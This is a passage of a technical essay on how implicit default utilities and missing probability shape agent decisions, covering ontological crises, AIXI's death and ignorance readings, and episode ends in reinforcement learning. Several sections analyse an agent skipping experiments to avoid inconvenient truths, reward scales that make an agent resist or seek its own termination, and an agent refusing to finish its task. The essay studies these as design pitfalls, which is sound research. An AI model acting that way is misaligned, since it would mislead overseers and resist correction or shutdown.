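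The scale from 0 to 1 can give the wrong answer, because it treats an undescribed state like one without diamond. On that scale, B leads A by only 2 tonnes' worth of utility. But anyone who thinks broken atoms are worse than no diamond by more than 10 tonnes' worth should choose A.

### Learning that the theory was false

An agent can leave the domain of its theory by learning that the theory was always false, or by bringing about conditions in which a theory that used to work fails. A default value affects these two cases differently.

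For the agent that learns, the exit probability is the probability that the universe follows nuclear physics. No action can change the laws of physics, so this probability is the same for every option, and a constant default cancels out as it did for the closed ice-cream shop. The agent ranks its options only by what they would achieve in a universe of classical atoms, as if it were certain that the atomic theory was true. This is why Arbital can treat a constant utility for universes made of quarks as equivalent to giving those universes a probability of zero.

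Suppose that the agent gives nuclear physics a probability of 0.999 and the giant atomic computer a probability of 0.001. It can build a factory that makes 70 tonnes of diamond if nuclear physics is true, but none outside the simulation. Or it can perform an odd ritual that makes no diamond in a nuclear universe, but leads to one tonne outside the simulation. If the utility function gives a nuclear universe a default value equal to v tonnes of diamond, the factory has an expected utility of 0.999v and the ritual 0.999v + 0.001, so the agent performs the ritual. If the utility function had recognised nuclear carbon, the factory would have had an expected utility of 69.93 and the ritual 0.001.

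This ranking stays the same under every change of scale, but it is still terrible. An affine-equivariant default, such as the utility of the worst listed outcome, doesn't improve it, because any single number cancels in the same way. The agent needs different utilities for different nuclear states if it is to care about the universe it almost certainly lives in.

Arbital compares the agent to a person who learns that everything consists of atoms and concludes that love and other people are meaningless. Human desires attach to people as the brain normally represents them. When this person pictures a cloud of atoms instead, they feel no desire and mistake that for a discovery about what matters.

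### Steering beyond the theory's range

In the other case, the atomic theory is right about ordinary conditions and fails only when the agent heats matter until atoms break apart. The options have different exit probabilities: 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 1 for C. The default therefore no longer cancels, and it makes leaving the theory's range more or less attractive to the agent. On the scale from 0 to 1, B is as good as a certain 72 tonnes of diamond, but on the scale from 1 to 2 it is only as good as a certain 52. On the scale from −1 to 0, the agent prefers C, which breaks its carbon atoms apart, to a certain 99 tonnes.

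An affine-equivariant default helps here because it keeps the value of broken atoms in the same position relative to the values of the tonnages. That position may still be wrong, but a programmer can at least see what it is.

The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) discusses both cases as concept extrapolation, which its summary describes as extending a concept sensibly to situations where things are different. Examples include the concept of mass after learning that the world obeys special relativity, and the concept of a hot dog when a picture shows a new combination of sausage and bread. But a programmer who tests an agent only on new theories could never find out that its default was dangerous, because the default would cancel out every time.

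A badly designed agent can manipulate what it learns to raise its expected utility. Suppose it scores each possible future with the model it will hold at that time, and assigns a default utility if it has abandoned the atomic theory. Running an experiment that could overturn the theory then creates a chance of getting the default, which the agent can avoid by skipping the experiment. If the default is low, the agent avoids finding out the truth, and if it is high, the agent looks for reasons to abandon its theory. An agent that scores futures with its present hypotheses doesn't have this problem, since an experiment can't affect which hypothesis is true.

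### Translating new states into old ones

De Blanc called the situation of an agent that changes its model of the world an *ontological crisis*. The term also applies to people, and LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that old goals no longer make sense. In the corridor example, de Blanc's remedy was to translate each new position into a mixture of old ones. In general, if φ(t|s) is the probability of old state t in the translation of new state s, then

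U_new(s) = Σ φ(t|s)·U_old(t)

with one term for each old state t. Different new states can have different utilities, so the agent has a reason to choose between them.

The difficult part is finding φ. De Blanc wanted it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels, and to pair states almost one to one if the models are almost the same. His method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves probabilistically to a new state, and the agent makes an observation whose probabilities depend on that state.

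The method also uses a second translation, ψ, from old states to new ones. One test of φ and ψ together starts from a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back. The outcome should match the new model's prediction. A second test does the same in the opposite direction. The translated states should also lead to the right observations.

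To measure how far the predictions differ, de Blanc used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ p·log(p/q). It is zero if the distributions P and Q agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to things that are likely under P. Let T be a model's table of probabilities for moving between states under an action x, and let A be its table of probabilities for observations. Following his description, the best φ and ψ are those that minimise

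Σₓ [D(T_new ‖ ψ·T_old·φ) + D(T_old ‖ φ·T_new·ψ)] + D(A_new ‖ A_old·φ) + D(A_old ‖ A_new·ψ)

The products apply from right to left, so ψ·T_old·φ means translating into the old model, acting there, and translating back. Each D sums the divergences over all starting states.

De Blanc tried this on his corridor of four positions that turn out to be five. The agent sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. A program started from random translations and kept making changes that reduced the total. It ended in several different places, each of which no small change could improve. The best result from ten runs was this:

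| New position | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as de Blanc expected. He thought standing one step short was just about defensible, because the corridor is longer than the agent believed, but he found any other answer counterintuitive.

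He also reported that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end positions, but the new middle position comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and as one of its neighbours with a probability of about 0.715. The translation mostly loses the difference between these positions, which does no harm here because the agent was never trying to reach any of them.

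### Why the probabilities must add up to one

If each new state's probabilities add up to 1, replacing every old utility u with au + b turns the new utility U_new(s) into a·U_new(s) + b, so the translation is affine-equivariant, like any average with fixed weights. If they add up to only 1 − d, the result is a·U_new(s) + b − d·b. The extra term −d·b is the same one that arises from leaving the list, with the missing probability d in place of the exit probability. Omitting probability d has the same effect as assigning it to an old state whose utility is fixed at 0.

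Even a rounding error can do this. The printed probabilities for the new middle position add up to 0.999. If the old utilities are 1 for the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, the missing 0.001 makes no difference. If they are 1,001 for the right-hand end and 1,000 elsewhere, the middle position gets 999, which is 1 below its neighbours, while the right-hand end is 1 above them. If they are −1,999 for the right-hand end and −2,000 elsewhere, the middle position gets −1,998, so the agent stops there instead of walking to the right-hand end.

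Dividing each row by its total removes the error and is the right repair for rounding. But if a programmer left out the probability because part of a new state resembles nothing in the old model, dividing by the total gives the unfamiliar part the average utility of the familiar part. That utility no longer depends on the scale, but it is still a guess.

### When no old state is a good match

De Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. He left continuous models and models with time steps of different lengths to others.

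Even with better algorithms, the translation would be limited because it gives each new state an average of old states' utilities. No new state can be rated better than the best old state or worse than the worst. In the atomic theory, carbon atoms never appear or disappear, so the agent believes it can't have more than 100 tonnes of diamond. Under nuclear physics it could fuse helium into carbon and make 1,000 tonnes. The translation has to match that outcome to old states with at most 100 tonnes, so the other 900 tonnes add no utility. The translation also can't represent a disaster worse than having no diamond.

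The method always returns the best match, even if it is poor. A large remaining divergence would be a warning, but the formula for the new utilities doesn't use it. A programmer could let φ give some probability to "no match", but would then have to choose a utility for "no match", which again means choosing a default value.

A match can also be wrong for the goal even when it is good for prediction. A carbon-14 atom has six protons and forms the same bonds as carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons. Whether it belongs in a diamond depends on what the agent was supposed to value. Arbital compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the features of human brains, a question that knowing all the facts about the brains doesn't settle. De Blanc's translation depends only on how the two models behave, so an agent that wants hard stones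 and one that wants stones without radioactive atoms would get the same translation if their models were the same.

When several matches seem possible, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers instead of optimising for a probability-weighted mixture of the matches. De Blanc's averages are in effect such a mixture. Asking is safer if the agent can still identify its programmers. But if its instructions define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and it now finds only quantum fields, it has the same trouble identifying programmers as identifying diamonds.

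### Other ways to carry a goal across

Arbital also considers giving the agent a description of carbon's structure and having it search for matching objects each time its model changes. The description might specify an object with six each of three kinds of smaller parts and bonds to four similar objects. This would let the agent find diamonds without knowing in advance where its new model represents them. But the count would again be 0 both when there is no diamond and when the search fails to find any.

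One commenter on the Arbital page objects that the whole problem comes from specifying the goal in a fixed ontology, which nobody would do with a realistic agent. An agent that had learned from its observations what a programmer is could use the same learning process after its model of physics changed. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem. The objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone would build AIXI-atomic, but a learned goal would still need default values for states unlike anything the agent has learned from.

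*Ontology, lost purposes, and instrumental goals*, a forum post, points out that even an agent with a badly defined goal needs sound concepts to function. If it builds a second agent to protect itself, it will give that agent a good understanding of the physical world and rules for handling new physics. The post raises the question of whether designers could exploit this. The diamond-making agent would need a good concept of nuclear carbon to predict its experiments, but its utility function would still have to refer to that concept, which is the rebinding problem.

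In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when a concept is guaranteed to survive a change of theory. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if we can work out its value from either part alone and if, once we know that value, neither part gives us any more information about the other. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can work it out from either of two distant regions, and once we know it, the molecules in one region give us no more information about those in the other.

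Wentworth and Lorell proved that Bob's variables then determine Alice's, as long as Bob's variables also explain every connection between the two parts. They also proved the converse. Bob could use the first part itself as his variable, so his variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's only if the first part alone determines hers. The same argument applies to the second part. If the old goal depends only on a natural latent, each new state corresponds to exactly one value of that latent. The probabilities then add up to one automatically, with no implicit zero.

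But natural latents don't always exist, and the proof requires both theories to make the same predictions about the parts in question. The guarantee could help an agent that has learned new physics keep its concept of diamond in ordinary chemistry, where the atomic theory already predicted correctly. It doesn't assign a utility to states outside the range where the old theory worked, such as the broken atoms in option C.

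The definition in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a similar limit. It treats an ontology as a function that turns each situation into a list of numbers, one for each feature. A *linear ontology translation* must reproduce the old features exactly in every situation, as weighted sums of the new ones. Any utility function over the old features then carries over unchanged, whatever its scale. But the definition assumes that the old ontology gave every situation a list of features, so the translation can't supply a value for a situation that the old ontology couldn't describe.

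*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay about how a capable model can learn from a weaker one without copying its mistakes, makes a more tentative suggestion, which is to treat the weaker model's claims as soft evidence. If a claim has odds of 2 to 1, the learner might double them to 4 to 1, which raises its probability from 2/3 to 4/5 rather than to certainty. A limit on the weaker model's total influence would also keep the learner from imitating it. The essay presents this as possible progress on ontological crises, but describes the formal details as rushed and says the idea offers no new hope for generalising to unfamiliar conditions.

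In the diamond case, the agent would treat its old utility function as evidence about which nuclear states are valuable, and could overrule that function where it fits badly. For states on which the old function provides no evidence, the agent would fall back on the utilities it had assumed beforehand, so those assumptions would contain the default value.

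## The theoretical agent AIXI: missing probability read as death or as ignorance

Arbital's AIXI-atomic is a cut-down version of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. AIXI tries to maximize the numerical rewards it receives rather than pursue a specific goal such as making diamond, so there is no list of outcomes that a programmer could leave incomplete. It still has a default value of zero, which nobody wrote into its definition but which arises because the probabilities in AIXI's beliefs can add up to less than one.

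### How AIXI learns and chooses

At each step, AIXI takes an action and then receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its *history* is the record of all its actions and percepts so far. AIXI doesn't know what rules produce its percepts, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and starts by giving each environment ν the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

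Here K(ν) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of its shortest description. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. After each percept, AIXI raises the weights of environments that predicted it well and lowers the others. AIXI's prediction is the weighted average of all the environments' predictions.

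A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every history. Its value in an environment ν is its expected total reward:

V(π) = Σₜ γₜ · Σₕ ν(h)·r(h)

The inner sum covers every history h of t steps that can occur under the policy π. The probability of h is ν(h), and the reward at its last step is r(h). The discount weights γₜ make later rewards count for less and add up to one in the examples below. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under its averaged prediction.

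In von Neumann and Morgenstern's terms, an outcome is a complete, infinite history, and its utility is the discounted sum of its rewards. Adding b to every reward adds b to the utility of every infinite history. Leike and Hutter (2017) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that this doesn't affect the agent's choices as long as the environment's probabilities add up to one.

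No computer can run AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's choices, because telling whether two actions have exactly the same value is so hard. Such programs do exist for agents that accept any action within a small margin of the best. Theorists study AIXI as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, describes it as the upper bound of a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones.

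### Why the probabilities fall short of one

AIXI's beliefs build on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. A year earlier, Hilary Putnam had pointed out that no program can eventually predict correctly on every sequence of 0s and 1s that a computer can generate. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents the method as an attempt to get round this obstacle. For any candidate program, a computer can build a sequence by repeatedly running the program on the symbols so far and choosing as the next symbol one to which the program gives a probability of at most 1/2. The program never becomes confident of the right answer on this sequence.

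A similar argument applies to functions that take a whole number and return another. Suppose a program could list all such functions that a computer can calculate, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Then a computer could also calculate g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, but g differs from every fₙ at n, so the list is incomplete. The argument fails if the list may include programs that run forever on some inputs. The program for g can then be on the list, because it may never give an answer when its input is its own position in the list.

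Solomonoff's method, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, uses the same solution. It averages over programs that may stop making predictions, and AIXI does this too. Suppose two programs of equal weight fit everything AIXI has seen. One predicts a reward of 1 at the next step, while the other runs forever without producing another percept. AIXI then assigns a probability of 1/2 to the reward of 1 and does not assign the remaining 1/2 to any percept.

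Probabilities with such gaps form a *semimeasure*. A semimeasure ν gives each finite sequence x a probability at least as high as the total for its one-symbol continuations:

ν(x) ≥ Σₐ ν(xa)

If the two sides are equal for every x, and the empty sequence has probability one, ν is an ordinary probability measure. Otherwise, some probability is missing. After a history h and an action a, the missing probability is

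L(h, a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h, a)

with one term for each possible percept e.

AIXI can't eliminate the missing probability by discarding the programs that stop, because no algorithm can identify them all. A mixture without them exists mathematically, but Leike and Hutter proved that no program can produce approximations that converge to its predictions. Scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one is another option, but it also assigns a value to the missing probability.

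### Missing probability as death

The formula for V(π) has a term for a history of t steps only if the agent receives a percept at step t. If the percepts stop earlier, the formula adds nothing for that step. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions.

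One could also model death as an *absorbing state*, a state that the agent never leaves once it has entered it. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models are equivalent if the reward in the absorbing state is 0. For any environment μ with missing probability, they construct an environment μ′ that produces every ordinary percept with the same probability as μ. In place of the missing probability, μ′ produces a "death percept" with a reward of 0, then repeats it forever, whatever the agent does. The probabilities in μ′ add up to one. The value of a policy in μ′ is

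V′(π) = Σₜ γₜ · [Σ μ(h)·r(h) + Σ μ′(h)·0] = V(π)

where the first inner sum covers histories in which the agent is still alive at step t, and the second covers those in which it is dead. The dead histories contribute nothing, so every policy has the same value in μ′ as in μ, and an agent that maximises value behaves the same way in both. It acts as if someone had set the reward for being dead to zero, although this number appears nowhere in its definition.

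Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment. Martin and colleagues assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value, since otherwise the agent has no interesting decision to make. An action that certainly leads to death has a value of 0, because every term in the sum that defines its value has a probability of 0.

If no reward is negative, any action with a nonzero value must have a positive value. That is higher than the value of certain death, which is 0, so the agent avoids certain death if such an action is available. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value, so the agent chooses certain death.

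Martin and colleagues argue that the implicit reward for death stays at 0 when someone shifts the other rewards. No outcome is then worse than death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and none is better if they lie between −1 and 0. They conclude that the range of rewards determines how strongly the agent tries to preserve itself.

The size of the effect follows from the formula for V(π). Let S(π) be the discounted share of steps at which the agent expects to be alive:

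S(π) = Σₜ γₜ · P(the agent is alive at step t)

Replacing every reward r with ar + b changes the value of a policy to

a·V(π) + b·S(π) = a·V(π) + b − b·(1 − S(π))

This has the same form as the penalty for leaving the list, with 1 − S(π) in place of the exit probability. A positive b therefore shifts the agent's preference towards policies under which it lives longer, and a negative b towards those under which it dies sooner.

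Martin and colleagues mention the direct fix, which is to add the death state to the model and set its reward explicitly. Anyone who rescales the other rewards can then rescale this one too, but someone has to choose its value.

### A risky action on four reward scales

The theorems are about certain death, but most decisions involve smaller risks, where the agent's preference can reverse even while all rewards are positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a small "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a probability of 1/2 of ending before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

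An agent that always chooses action 1 gets the full discounted sum, which is 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on, so its value is

2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

The agent therefore prefers the safe action.

Wyeth and Hutter don't add a constant to the rewards in this example. If we add c to both, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 + c, since the agent is alive at every step. Always choosing action 2 is worth (2 + c)/3, because the steps the agent survives carry 1/3 of the total discounted weight. The two values are equal at c = −1/2, and below that the agent prefers action 2. The table adds a third option, an action that ends the interaction for certain.

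| Added to each reward | Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | End at once | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1, 2, end |
| −3/4 | 1/4 and 5/4 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 0 | 2, 1, end |
| −3/2 | −1/2 and 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 2, end, 1 |
| −3 | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 | 0 | end, 2, 1 |

In the second row, both rewards are positive, so the agent avoids certain death, as the theorem requires. But it accepts a 1/2 chance of dying at every step, so its chance of surviving ten steps is less than one in a thousand. Someone who keeps all rewards positive to make an agent cautious could still get an agent that takes this risk.

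Shifting the rewards by c while keeping the value of death at zero makes each step at which the agent is dead worth −c on the original scale, as with the default for Dublin. Two thirds of the discounted steps under action 2 are dead steps, so the agent prefers action 2 to action 1 once a dead step is worth more than 1/2. Shifting the rewards down by 3/4 therefore has the same effect on the agent's choices as keeping the original rewards and giving the agent 3/4 for each dead step.

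### What surviving teaches the agent

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its probability of dying. Martin and colleagues proved that as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the probability that its next action will kill it tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is. For each risky environment there is a safe twin, which gives the possible percepts the same relative probabilities but has no probability missing. Whenever the agent survives a real risk, the twin has assigned the percept a higher probability than the true environment did, so AIXI shifts weight towards the twin. The agent can't learn from the only event that would favour the risky environment, which is its own death.

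The perilous environment, with rewards of 1 and 2 again, can illustrate this. Suppose an agent considers only this environment and its safe twin, in which action 2 always pays 2. If w is its probability for the perilous one, always choosing action 2 has a value of

w × 2/3 + (1 − w) × 2 = 2 − (4/3)·w

This exceeds the safe action's value of 1 if w is below 3/4. An agent that starts with w = 1/2 therefore chooses action 2, and each survival halves the odds of the perilous environment. After ten survivals, w has fallen to 1/1,025. An agent that starts with w = 9/10 chooses action 1. Both environments assign the same probabilities to what follows action 1, so this agent never receives evidence about which environment it is in, and w stays at 9/10.

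Martin and colleagues give a similar example, in which one action is always safe and the other amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it may believe indefinitely that jumping is fatal. It comes to expect that it will live forever, but it may still believe that something could kill it.

The position of the zero matters less as the agent's estimate of the missing probability shrinks. At w = 1/2, adding more than 1 to both rewards makes the agent switch from action 2 to action 1. After ten survivals, the amount added must exceed about 1,535. For an action the agent avoids, like the cliff, that estimate may never shrink, so the position of the zero may continue to matter as much as it did at the start.

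Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the zero as a safeguard. If designers gave an agent only negative rewards, it would try to end itself as soon as it was capable enough, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They would not have to specify which behaviour should trigger the shutdown. Martin and colleagues concede that such an agent would be dangerous, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself is a serious design problem.

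The proposal also depends on missing probability being related to death. A program in AIXI's mixture could predict that an agent with destroyed hardware receives blank observations and the lowest possible reward forever. Under that prediction no probability is missing, so the implicit zero doesn't apply to the destruction. Another program might stop producing percepts when nothing dangerous is happening. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

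### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret the missing probability as the agent's ignorance. When a program stops producing percepts, it has failed to predict what comes next, but the world may well continue. The missing probability belongs to some continuation of the history, but the agent's beliefs don't determine which one.

An agent in this position has many probability distributions that fit its beliefs. The usual term for such a collection is a *credal set*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) defines it as a closed and convex set of distributions, which means that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. The credal set of a semimeasure ν contains every probability measure p that gives each event A at least as much probability as ν does:

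p(A) ≥ ν(A)

One of Wyeth and Hutter's examples is a semimeasure over sequences of 0s and 1s that gives each symbol a 1/4 probability of coming first, so half of the probability is missing at the start. None is missing after that. The semimeasure's credal set contains every way of dividing the missing half between the two symbols, so the probability that the sequence starts with 0 can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

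Suppose that a bet on this sequence pays 5 units of utility if it starts with 0 and 1 unit if it starts with 1. The expected payoff ranges from 2, if the whole missing half goes to 1, to 4, if it all goes to 0. To compare the bet with another option, the agent needs a rule for turning this range into one number. Wyeth and Hutter examine the *Choquet integral*, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For payoffs f that are never negative, it is

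∮ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db

The formula adds up, over all levels b, the probability that the payoff is at least b. In the bet, this probability is 1 for every level up to 1, because both symbols pay at least 1. Between 1 and 5, only sequences that start with 0 pay enough, and their probability under ν is 1/4. The integral is therefore 1 × 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 2.

This is the lowest expected payoff in the credal set, and that is no accident. For semimeasures of the kind AIXI uses, the Choquet integral of a bounded payoff always equals the worst case:

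∮ f dν = min ∫ f dp

where p ranges over the whole credal set. An agent that maximises this quantity picks the policy with the best worst case.

Worst-case filling is affine-equivariant. Adding b to every payoff raises the expected payoff under each p by b, so the minimum also rises by b. Multiplying every payoff by a > 0 multiplies the minimum by a. If the bet's payoffs each rise by 4, from 5 and 1 to 9 and 5, its worst case also rises by 4, from 2 to 6.

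### When the worst case is zero

Wyeth and Hutter proved that the usual value function equals the Choquet integral if the set of possible rewards is finite, contains 0 and contains no negative number. The worst way to continue any history is then to receive 0 at every later step, which is what the implicit death state provides. A finite set of rewards in the standard range from 0 to 1 meets these conditions if it includes 0. AIXI then behaves the same whether we regard it as expecting death or as ignorant and pessimistic.

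The perilous environment doesn't meet the condition, because its only rewards are 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for always choosing action 2 is therefore higher than 2/3. Filling in the number is easy. The worst continuation pays 1 per step, and two thirds of the discounted steps are missing, so the integral is 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. After adding c to both rewards, the worst continuation pays 1 + c, and the integral is

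(2 + c)/3 + 2(1 + c)/3 = 4/3 + c

Always choosing action 1 is worth 1 + c. Action 2 is worth 1/3 more whatever the value of c, so changing c cannot reverse the preference.

The pessimistic agent chooses action 2, which could end everything, because the safe action already gives the lowest reward this agent considers possible. The agent doesn't know what follows action 2, but by its own beliefs the reward can't be lower and might be higher.

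The result changes if the set of possible rewards also includes 0, even if neither action ever pays 0. The worst continuation is then 0 per step, and action 2 is worth 2/3 again. Here is how the two policies compare under different ways of filling the gap:

| What fills the missing steps | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 0 | 1 + c | (2 + c)/3 | depends on c |
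| Lowest possible reward, if the rewards are 1 and 2 | 1 + c | 4/3 + c | action 2 |
| Lowest possible reward, if 0 is also possible | 1 + c | 2/3 + c | action 1 |
| Highest possible reward | 1 + c | 2 + c | action 2 |

When all rewards go up by c, the added 0 in the third row becomes c, so the preference for action 1 is as stable as the opposite preference in the second row. In general, the agent chooses action 2 if the lowest possible reward on the original scale is above 1/2. Worst-case filling removes the dependence on the zero point, but the choice still depends on which rewards the designer counts as possible, as it did when liquorice was added to the list of ice creams.

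If any rewards are negative, the worst possible continuation is worth less than zero. A worst-case agent therefore avoids missing probability, even where the usual value function counts it as zero and so ranks it above a negative continuation. With rewards of −2 and −1 in the perilous environment, ending at once has a value of 0 under the usual formula and ranks first. Under the worst case, its value is −2, the same as always choosing action 1 and lower than the −5/3 from always choosing action 2.

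### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter themselves concede the strongest objection to worst-case filling, which is that reading missing probability as ignorance doesn't inherently justify pessimism. If an agent doesn't know what will follow, the best continuation fits its beliefs as well as the worst one does, and the table shows that filling the gap with the highest reward is equally stable under a change of scale. So is any fixed-weight average of the highest and lowest rewards, as in Hurwicz's rule. With possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a weight of α on the highest, each missing step is worth 2α. The perilous action is then worth 2/3 + (4/3)·α, so the agent chooses it if α is above 1/4, but the semimeasure doesn't determine α.

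Wyeth and Hutter give a technical reason to prefer the worst case. Suppose a program can approximate an agent's utilities and probabilities from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true values. They proved that it can then do the same for worst-case values, as long as the utilities are continuous and never negative. Roughly, the program can start by assigning all probability to the worst continuations. As it runs the environments for longer, it moves some of that probability to particular better continuations, which can only raise the estimate. Under the death interpretation, negative rewards can make the estimate fall, because it drops when the program assigns more probability to the agent surviving and receiving a negative reward.

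This is a real but modest advantage for theorists. Wyeth and Hutter note that it doesn't directly improve on Leike and Hutter's approximations to AIXI, which only need to converge, from either side. It also doesn't show that pessimism is more reasonable than optimism. If we fill the gap with the best continuation instead, the same reasoning in reverse gives estimates that only ever fall towards the true value. And a number being easier to calculate is no evidence about what happens after a program stops predicting.

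A more practical argument for some pessimism is that an agent can steer only towards results it can predict. If it usually does better than chance by planning well, it should expect to do worse when it has no predictions to plan with. This supports a default below what the agent normally achieves, but not one as low as the worst possible outcome. The argument doesn't settle which action the agent would choose in the perilous environment, because a default below the safe action's reward could still be above or below 1/2 per step, the value at which the choice switches.

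Wyeth announced the paper in *AIXI with general utility functions*, where he described the result as one line of evidence that pessimism in the face of ignorance might be natural and wrote that its implications need further study. He was firmer in saying that nobody had sufficiently justified reading missing probability as death. One advantage of the death reading is that a designer can assign a separate utility to every history that ends. For instance, a designer who wants an agent to value completing a task could give a high utility to histories that end after the task and a low one to those that end before it. Wyeth and Hutter show that Choquet integrals can't reproduce every such assignment.

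Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, had to make the same choice for a pessimistic variant of AIXI. The true rewards of their agent lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs also allow for a large negative reward, −L. They list three ways to value a reward that a semimeasure leaves undefined: average only over the cases in which the reward exists, use a default such as 0, or restrict the modelled rewards to the range from 0 to 1 and use −L as the default. They describe the last option as an instance of the Choquet integral, citing Wyeth and Hutter. They chose 0 for simplicity and expect their results to hold for averaging and for any default between −L and 1.

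This expectation doesn't mean the agent would make the same choices under each default, because their results are guarantees about how well the agent learns and which unprecedented events it avoids causing. Suppose an action has a 99 per cent chance of a reward of 0.9 and a 1 per cent chance of an undefined one, and let L be 100. The action's expected reward is 0.9 when averaged over the defined cases, 0.891 with a default of 0, and −0.109 with a default of −L, which is worse than a certain reward of 0.

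Ignorance is only part of Ebtekar and Cohen's case for pessimism. They also want an agent to avoid unfamiliar situations because its rewards may no longer match its designers' intentions there, and they accept that it will miss some harmless opportunities. This is a reason to set a low default on purpose, but the designer then has to decide how large the penalty should be relative to ordinary rewards.

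## Reinforcement learning: ended episodes and unvisited states

AIXI can't run on any computer, but programmers build working agents that maximise the same kind of sum. In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. Like AIXI, it receives a reward after each action and looks for a policy with a high expected sum of discounted rewards, called the *return*. A discount factor γ shrinks each reward by the same proportion for every step of delay:

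G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 10 steps away counts for about 90 per cent of its full value, and one 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent.

Many reinforcement learning tasks consist of *episodes*, which end when, for example, a game is over or a robot falls or reaches its goal. The agent needs a value for whatever comes after the end. It also needs a starting value for actions it has never tried. Programmers commonly use zero for both.

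### Half a point per step

The end of an episode, like AIXI's death, is equivalent to an absorbing state with a reward of 0. Textbooks use this equivalence so that one formula covers tasks that end and tasks that don't.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 gets 0.5 points per step. If it finishes its task after 10 steps, its return is about 4.8. If it never finishes, its return is 0.5/0.01 = 50, so it has a strong reason not to finish. If it gets −0.5 points per step instead, the two returns are −4.8 and −50, and it should finish as soon as it can.

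More generally, let r be the reward per step, and let V be the value of having finished. An agent that finishes after T steps gets more than one that never finishes by

γᵀ·(V − r/(1 − γ))

Finishing is therefore better than going on forever if its value V is higher than r/(1 − γ). If V is 0, finishing is better only if r is negative. Adding b to every reward before the end raises the return by b·(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which has the same form as the fee for leaving the list, with γᵀ as the exit probability. For an episode of ten steps with γ ≈ 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.9, so the zeros after the end account for about nine tenths of the total discounted weight.

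In program code, this zero is easy to miss. *ReBound* (2026), which is about learning to drive at speed, writes out the standard target for estimating an action's value:

r + γ·(1 − c)·max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate of the return from taking action a′ in the next state s′, and the maximum is over all actions. The number c is 1 if the car has just collided with something and 0 otherwise, so at a collision the second term is zero and the program learns from the immediate reward alone. A car that earns 1 point per step therefore loses up to 100 points of future reward by crashing. If the car instead loses 1 point per step until it reaches the finish, crashing avoids up to 100 points of future losses, so the designer has to add a crash penalty larger than the losses avoided.

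### Learned rewards that never change sign

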